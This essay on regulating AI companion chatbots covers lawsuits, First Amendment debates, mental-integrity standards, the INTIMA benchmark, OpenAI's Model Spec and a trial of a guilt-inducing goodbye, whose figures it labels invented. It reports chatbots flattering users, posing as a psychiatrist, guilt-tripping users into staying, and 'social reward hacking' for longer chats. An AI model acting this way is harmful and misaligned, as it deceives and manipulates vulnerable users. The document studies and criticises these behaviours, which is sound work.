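Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026. The House of Representatives had approved the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors break reminders and information about crisis services. Another proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from using AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would protect minors but stop states from passing their own laws on the same matters.

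### Court cases

The best-known American case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who died by suicide after talking to a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company. According to an essay published by CAFE, a legal media company, Character.AI claimed that its chatbots' words were protected speech and that a federal law shielded it from liability as an online service. It also said that other causes explained the death, including the boy's existing mental health problems and his access to a gun.

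In May 2025 the judge let the case go ahead on the theory that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as speech. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app caused the death or the company was liable.

Other families have sued Character.AI, and OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025. State governments have brought cases as well, each of which relies on a familiar kind of wrong:

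- **Kentucky** sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors.
- **Pennsylvania** sued the same company in May 2026 over a character called Emilie, which presented itself as a psychiatrist.
- **Florida** sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026, alleging that they had misled people into thinking ChatGPT had clinical expertise.

A court may reject these allegations. But the choice of claims supports Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel's view that older concepts can address much of the problem. The lawyers didn't need a right to mental integrity to complain about a chatbot that claims to be a doctor. Such a right might help most with Kentucky's complaint about addictive design, because a design can be addictive without deceiving anybody.

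Causation is likely to be hard to prove in all the cases about deaths and psychological injury. Character.AI's reply about a user's existing illness resembles the AI Act's exception for outside events. But a regulator can enforce a rule about a particular design without working out why one teenager died.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech, so American companies can challenge many of these laws. CAFE describes two briefs in the Setzer case. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued that a chatbot's answers result from editorial choices that people make when they train and design it. It also argued that chatbots should be protected because the Supreme Court protects video games, even though players interact with them. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argued that users have a right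 to receive information, and to use tools to produce it, whether or not the chatbot has any rights.

The argument about users is hard to answer by pointing out that a machine wrote the words, because an adult who wants to read a chatbot's views on grief has an interest in doing so regardless of who composed them. Speech can also influence people's emotions without losing protection. A charismatic speaker can lawfully give followers a false picture of the world, so long as the speaker avoids fraud and incitement.

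The essay bases its reply on freedom of thought. Free speech is valuable partly because people can take in what they hear, assess it and respond. If a chatbot destroys someone's ability to distinguish reality from simulation, that reason for protecting speech no longer applies to its output. On this view, limiting the chatbot could protect the freedom of thought that the First Amendment depends on.

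This is persuasive for a user who has lost touch with reality, but few users have. The essay also acknowledges that if officials could decide which AI conversations undermine free thought, they could use that power to censor political opinions, and authoritarian governments would probably copy them. It therefore suggests starting with duties to study how chatbots affect users and to disclose psychological design techniques.

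A better reply may be to separate what a chatbot says from how a company delivers it. A law against agreeing with users about politics would restrict the ideas a chatbot can express, while a law against timing messages at random to create a habit would not. This resembles the distinction between influences that give reasons and influences that bypass reasoning. The distinction is imperfect because the First Amendment protects music, which also moves people without giving them reasons. Rules on sycophancy or feigned need would be more vulnerable to challenge than rules on timing because they concern what the chatbot says.

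A California case about social media gives this approach some support. The state bars platforms from showing children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). But a chatbot company could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it, because a companion writes new sentences, while a feed selects posts that other people wrote.

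Disclosure rules can be challenged too, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Bilyk (2026) reports in *No 1st Amend exception for CA* that California faced a lawsuit in October 2026 over a law requiring mental health warnings on social media. A notice that a chatbot isn't human may be easier to defend, since it states an undisputed fact. A warning that companions cause dependence would be more vulnerable, because the company could point to how little the trials have established.

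## Can the standard be turned into a test of a particular system?

Researchers could test a chatbot for most of what a right to mental integrity forbids, but no existing test covers all of it. Benchmarks show how a model replies to emotional messages, and developers' evaluations show how often it breaks their rules. To find out whether a system violates anyone's right, an evaluator also has to learn how its replies affect people, whether they agreed to the influence, and whether it harmed them.

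### Cognitive integrity

In 2026 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposed a standard that regulators could apply before anyone becomes ill. CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems* defines cognitive integrity as people's capacity to engage autonomously in processes such as attention, decision-making and emotional regulation, and to act on their own goals "rather than being steered by external systems". Influence is compatible with cognitive integrity if people can in principle notice it, assess it against their goals and contest it, and if the system doesn't exploit what it knows about their weaknesses in ways that bypass deliberation.

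Ines, the translator whose companion sends tender messages at random times, can see every message. But she doesn't know about the schedule, so she can't judge whether it suits her or object to it. An opt-in setting would largely fix this.

The words "in principle" make the standard weaker than it looks. Ines could in principle discover the schedule by writing down the time of every message for a month. If that counted as being able to notice it, hardly any influence would fail the standard. A stricter version would count only what an ordinary user can notice with the information the company provides.

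CFG's standard doesn't require proof of harm, so it is closer to cognitive liberty than to Cassinadri's definition of mental integrity. CFG compares the standard to Zuk's account, because both protect mental processes even when no bad outcome has occurred.

CFG also wants regulators to look for evidence about mechanisms instead of diagnoses. A diagnosis often comes after months or years of harm, and mental illness has many causes. Suppose the office worker who can't cut down on her companion app becomes depressed. If a regulator had to prove that the app caused her depression, the company could point to her marriage, her job or her family history. Under CFG's approach, the regulator would only have to show that a specific feature acts on a known risk pathway. An experiment could establish within weeks, for example, that irregular rewards make people check the app more compulsively.

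CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* also argues that averages conceal harm. Studies of "screen time" combine people with very different weaknesses and habits, so they tend to find a small average effect even if the product is seriously harming some users. This is a good reason to study particular features and groups. But researchers would also find a small average effect if the product were harming nobody, so that finding isn't evidence of hidden harm.

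Evidence that a system influences users through a particular mechanism doesn't establish that it wrongs them. Friends who text at irregular times probably make people check their phones more, too, without wronging them. For young users, *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI* (Zarkos, 2026) usefully suggests focusing on design features that reduce their agency or foster dependency, without treating every emotionally meaningful conversation as harmful.

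CFG's approach also suggests a way to measure functional harm, the loss of a mental ability. CFG raises the concern that when AI meets needs such as coping with distress or connecting with others, people may stop using the abilities that once met them. It cites research in which developers learning a new programming language understood the language less well if they had AI write their solutions than if they asked AI for explanations.

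Researchers could test emotional skills in a similar way, by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that soothes them or one that helps them work out their own response. After several months, they could measure how well each group calms down after an upsetting task without a chatbot. None of the trials described earlier measured this.

### Asking the questions in a fixed order

A standard with several conditions is easier to apply if evaluators check them in a set order. Horiuchi has designed such a procedure for a different problem, assessing systems that infer people's mental states. Evaluators first check whether the system produces an output, such as a score or a label, that links a mental state to an identifiable person. Predicting the next word of a reply doesn't meet this condition by itself.

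| Question, in order | Result if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the system attribute a mental state to an identifiable person? | The procedure applies (if not, it ends here) |
| Does it use the attribution to intervene automatically in something important, without consent? | Presumptive prohibition |
| Is any part of this hidden from the person? | Presumptive prohibition, but only if the attribution is especially sensitive and someone uses it for a major decision or to manipulate the person |
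| Does someone use it for a major decision, such as whether to hire the person? | Tier 3 |
| Would refusing cost the person something important, with no real alternative? | Tier 3, or presumptive prohibition on the same terms as for hidden use |
| Is there a special risk, such as continuous monitoring or a vulnerable user? | At least Tier 2 |
| Could the system make a serious mistake that is hard to reverse? | At least Tier 3 |

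Everything else falls into Tier 1, where companies must explain the inference plainly, let people stop it without losing unrelated services, and let them delete the results. A mood diary that keeps its results on the user's phone would be a typical example. Tier 2 also requires companies to get permission, which people renew periodically, and to show that the inference works for different groups. Tier 3 adds independent review and a way for people to challenge the results.

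Two hypothetical companion apps both make users feel guilty for leaving. One sends everyone the same reproachful goodbye. The other secretly scores how much each user fears rejection and sends the reproach only to those with high scores. The second app would probably face presumptive prohibition because it covertly infers a vulnerability and exploits it. The first falls outside the procedure, although the message and the guilt may be the same.

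Horiuchi's procedure concerns what systems infer about people, so an evaluator of chatbots can borrow its format but not its questions. Two parts of the format seem particularly useful. Horiuchi checks for prohibited practices before deciding what safeguards a permitted practice needs, so a company can't excuse manipulation by adding a privacy notice. Horiuchi also requires a written record of each answer and someone responsible for it.

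Horiuchi also distinguishes the harm caused by wrong inferences from the harm caused by correct ones. An app that wrongly classifies a user as depressed may treat them badly, while one that correctly detects their fear of rejection can exploit it. So making a chatbot better at reading emotions doesn't necessarily make it safer. But Horiuchi describes the tiers as provisional rules, and nobody has shown that using them leads to better decisions.

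### What existing tests measure

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, built a benchmark of 368 messages that invite a chatbot to act as a companion. They started with 53 detailed Reddit posts about relationships with AI, identified the behaviours people described, and had three language models write messages that illustrate 31 of them. The messages fall into four categories:

- **Assistant traits**, such as giving the chatbot a name or a persona.
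- **Emotional investment**, such as losing track of time in a conversation.
- **User vulnerabilities**, such as grief or loneliness.
- **Relationship and intimacy**, such as declaring love or preferring the chatbot to people.

Another model then rates each reply for eight traits. Four reinforce companionship: flattery or excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to prolong the chat, and presenting AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries, for example by suggesting human support or declining to take on the role of a person.

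Kaffee and colleagues tested four models that are now old: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. All four reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Phi-4 least. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, Gemma-3 answered that this "brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)", while Claude encouraged the user to nurture human relationships as well.

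The differences between categories are more informative than the overall ranking. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but it and Gemma-3 were the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed a vulnerability. o3-mini did better with vulnerable users. Kaffee and colleagues find it especially worrying that boundaries weakened as users became more vulnerable.

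The INTIMA benchmark is useful for finding behaviour that might bypass someone's reasoning, but it doesn't show that any reply does so. Its label for prolonging a chat includes follow-up questions, which a good listener also asks. Each model answered each message only once, so the benchmark can't detect habits that form over months. It also doesn't measure consent or harm.

Other researchers have assessed conversations as they develop. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), Claude judged five times after every message whether a one-sided emotional bond was forming, and the system would step in only if all five judgements found that one was. This rule flagged all ten conversations with such a bond and none of the other 20. When three of the five judgements were enough, the system also wrongly flagged six of the ten conversations in which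 the chatbot was merely sycophantic.

Claude wrote all 30 conversations, so this was an easy test. The method also detects something other than violations. It flagged one conversation because the user's opening message called the chatbot the only source they trusted. That user may well need help, but the chatbot hadn't said anything yet, so the company couldn't have violated their rights in that conversation.

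Developers' evaluations come closer to testing for mental harm. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT avoids replies that might reinforce emotional reliance. According to Search Engine Journal, the company defines this as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards across sensitive conversations.

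We can't tell from a percentage reduction how many bad replies remain. A drop from 100 to 30 bad replies per million is a 70% reduction, but so is a drop from 100,000 to 30,000. OpenAI also decides what counts as falling short. The test examines what ChatGPT writes, so it can identify a risk of functional harm but can't show whether any user became less dependent.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which rates Claude conversations for disempowerment potential, comes closest among developers' studies to addressing cognitive liberty. However, a high rating doesn't show that Claude bypassed a user's reasoning or acted without their consent. According to the study, disempowerment potential appears to be increasing.

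### OpenAI's rules on agency and care

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care means attending to the circumstances of everyone a reply affects, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on.

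A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The model should ask whether the user means this as an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding, because ordering immediately would ignore the earlier request and refusing outright would take it too far.

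The same approach would work for the office worker. Suppose she has asked her chatbot not to let her talk past midnight, and at ten past twelve she wants to keep talking. An evaluator could run this conversation many times and count how often the model continues, refuses or asks. But the lava cake is an easy case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult ones. A harder test would have her say "just this once" every night for three weeks.

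Several of the rules correspond to parts of the right:

- **Bypassing influence.** The model shouldn't assume that people want a one-sided answer just because it thinks they would like to hear one. It can help them reflect, but shouldn't substitute its own judgement for theirs.
- **Consent.** If users ask how the model used its memories of them, it should answer fully and accurately, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains. This makes personal influence easier to notice, though only for people who think to ask.
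- **Functional harm.** The model should encourage contact with other people where that fits the user's goals, and shouldn't replace human relationships. If a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to learn, it should explain the trade-off and let them choose.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet these aims. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* reports that users and developers can change most of the rules (Constantin, 2026), so a company that builds a romantic companion on an OpenAI model might be able to relax some of them. An evaluator therefore has to test the finished product as well as the underlying model.

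The new Spec also drops most style instructions, including one to be warm, and leaves style largely to users' preferences. That respects people's choices, but in the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, moderately warm models increased attachment without being more helpful. Users may therefore choose a level of warmth without knowing how it is likely to affect them.

### An invented trial of a guilt-inducing goodbye

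An evaluator could run a randomised trial to judge a system by its effect on people. The numbers in this example are invented, and the example isn't a prediction, because guilt didn't explain why people stayed in De Freitas and colleagues' real farewell experiment.

Suppose a companion app has 20,000 users who are about to log off. The company randomly gives half of them a plain goodbye. The others get a guilt-inducing message in which the companion says it had hoped they cared enough to stay. A few minutes later, the company tells those in the second group who stayed why it sent the message, and asks whether they accept or reject the message's influence on them.

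| | Plain goodbye | Guilt-inducing goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Left | 9,600 | 8,400 |
| Stayed | 400 | 1,600 |
| Stayed, then rejected the influence | – | 960 |

Because the assignment was random, the two groups should be much alike. About 400 people in the guilt group would therefore have stayed after a plain goodbye too. If the tactic drives nobody away, all of them are among the 1,600 who stayed, and the tactic moved the rest:

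1,600 − 400 = 1,200 people

With groups of this size, chance could easily shift that figure by about 80 either way.

The 960 people who rejected the influence aren't necessarily among those 1,200. Someone who would have stayed anyway can also dislike finding out that the company tried to make them feel guilty. The trial doesn't reveal which people these were, but it does limit how many there can be:

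- **At most 960.** Everyone who rejected the influence was someone it had moved.
- **At least 560.** All 400 people who would have stayed anyway rejected it, which leaves 960 − 400 = 560.

So the tactic changed what 1,200 people did, and between 560 and 960 of them (47% to 80%) reject its influence.

The tactic might also annoy some people into leaving, but this can't bring the minimum below 560. Suppose it drives away 100 of the 400 who would have stayed after a plain goodbye. Then only 300 of the 1,600 who stayed would have done so anyway, so the tactic made 1,300 people stay. Of these, at least 960 − 300 = 660 reject its influence.

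The company could narrow the range by showing the guilt-inducing message to the 400 people who stayed after a plain goodbye and asking what they think of it. If 100 of them rejected it, the company could reasonably estimate that 960 − 100 = 860 of the 1,200 people the tactic swayed reject it. The estimate could be wrong because people may judge a message differently when it wasn't aimed at them.

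Rejecting an influence doesn't show that it bypassed reasoning. Some users may have stayed because they believed the companion was hurt, in which case the company deceived them. To test this, the company could show the guilt-inducing message to another 10,000 users after explaining that the companion has no feelings and that the message is meant to keep them talking. If only 500 stayed, most of the effect had depended on what people didn't know. If 1,500 still stayed, the guilt would seem to work even on people who know they have no reason to feel it, which would be much better evidence that the message bypasses reasoning.

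The trial also provides indirect evidence about consent. The 640 people who stayed and didn't reject the influence hadn't agreed to it beforehand. Their approval weakens any complaint they might make, but it doesn't mean the company had permission to influence them.

Some of the 8,400 people who left may have gone to bed feeling guilty, and a right to mental integrity protects people's mental states as well as their decisions. An evaluator who counted only those who stayed would miss any such guilt, so the company should ask people in both groups how they felt.

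Companies already have the users and software for such experiments, but outsiders usually don't. This is one reason CFG wants independent evaluators to have access to companies' data and wants safety evaluations to include effects on human thought and behaviour.

### Are a few extra minutes a mental harm?

Suppose the 1,200 people stayed four extra minutes on average. For most of them, this isn't a mental harm. They may have felt slightly guilty, but they lost no mental ability, and almost any significance threshold would exclude so small a change.

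A right to mental integrity protects each person's mind, so many trivial effects don't add up to one violation. The tactic took 4,800 minutes in total, or 80 hours, but no one person lost that much time. Trivial effects could still justify a regulation, just as a city can ban a noise that slightly annoys everyone.

A more harmful pattern could produce the same average, though. If 1,150 people stayed for two minutes and 50 stayed for 50 minutes, the average would still be four minutes. Those 50 might include people who can't bear to disappoint anyone and are losing sleep every night. The evaluator should look at how the extra time is distributed and follow up with the people who stayed longest.

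Repetition also matters. Four minutes a night is about 24 hours a year, which might be a pleasant habit. But if a user became anxious every time they tried to leave, or could no longer fall asleep without the companion's approval, that would be phenomenological or functional harm. A trial of one goodbye can't detect such harm, so the company would have to keep each user on the same version for months and measure their sleep, their distress and how easily they stop.

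Without evidence of harm, the case that the system violated mental integrity is incomplete under Cassinadri's definition, but a violation of cognitive liberty doesn't require harm. If the extra group shows that guilt kept people talking even when they knew they had no reason to feel guilty, and they hadn't agreed to be influenced this way, the company interfered with their control over their own minds.

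Even this verdict depends on how much interference people have to tolerate. A critic could say that four minutes are too trivial to violate any right. But the company gains from the tactic, between 560 and 960 of the people it swayed reject it, and users would lose nothing they value if they got a plain goodbye instead. These reasons seem enough to justify telling the company to stop, but probably not a large fine.

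### Other standards applied to the same goodbye

A well-being standard would judge the app by whether its users end up happier and healthier. The goodbye would almost certainly pass, since even four weeks of daily chatbot use had no discernible effect on health in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' trial. This standard is better at catching harms that don't bypass anyone's reasoning, such as sincere but terrible advice. But an app that secretly made people cheerful would also pass. CFG points out that the World Health Organization's definition of mental health includes coping with stress and realising one's abilities, so a well-being standard could cover more than mood. It would still treat people's control over their own minds as a means to being well.

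Consumer law already prohibits unfair practices. If the companion falsely says it is hurt, a regulator can object to the deception without any theory of the mind. But staying in a chat may not count as a commercial decision, and the company could argue that the average consumer wasn't misled or pressured, because 8,400 of the 10,000 users left.

CFG wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to treat everyone as vulnerable to some degree, which would make it harder to dismiss the 1,200 as unusual. Under this proposal, people could also bring claims together, using evidence about a whole population, when nobody can prove what caused one person's harm. Consumer law would still not cover a free companion that a hobbyist runs without any commercial purpose.

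In 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and another group of colleagues proposed socioaffective alignment, a standard specifically for relationships with AI. Alignment usually aims to make a system do what people want, but a companion can change what its user wants. Kirk and her colleagues therefore want developers to consider how the relationship develops, including whether it serves the user's long-term interests, whether the user's wishes remain their own, and whether it leaves room for other people. They warn about "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to get something its training rewards, such as a longer conversation, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

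The guilt-inducing goodbye looks like an early sign of this, even if it takes only a few minutes of each user's time. Socioaffective alignment is therefore good for catching slow changes that a single trial would miss. But it is a goal for developers, and it doesn't establish when a user has been wronged or what the company owes them. It is also less useful where there is no relationship, as when a chatbot manipulates someone in their first and only conversation.

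The standards come apart further if the details of the goodbye change. The table assumes that the guilt bypasses the user's reasoning.

| Version of the goodbye | Mental integrity | Cognitive liberty | Well-being | Consumer law | Socioaffective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It delays the user once, by four minutes | No violation | Probably a violation | No objection | Unclear | A warning sign |
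| It delays the user every night until they sleep badly | Probably a violation | Violation | Objection | Unclear | Objection |
| It persuades the user to buy an upgrade they can afford | No violation without mental harm | Violation | Probably no objection | Probably unlawful | Objection |
| The user knowingly chose a clingy character and can switch it off | No violation | No violation | Objection only if it goes badly | Probably lawful | Depends on how the relationship develops |

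The user who chose a clingy character is the hardest case for the standards based only on outcomes. Suppose they enjoy the sulking for a year, sleep a little worse and say it was worth it. The worse sleep might count against the app under a well-being standard, but on a rights-based standard the user was entitled to accept it, as long as they could still switch the sulking off.
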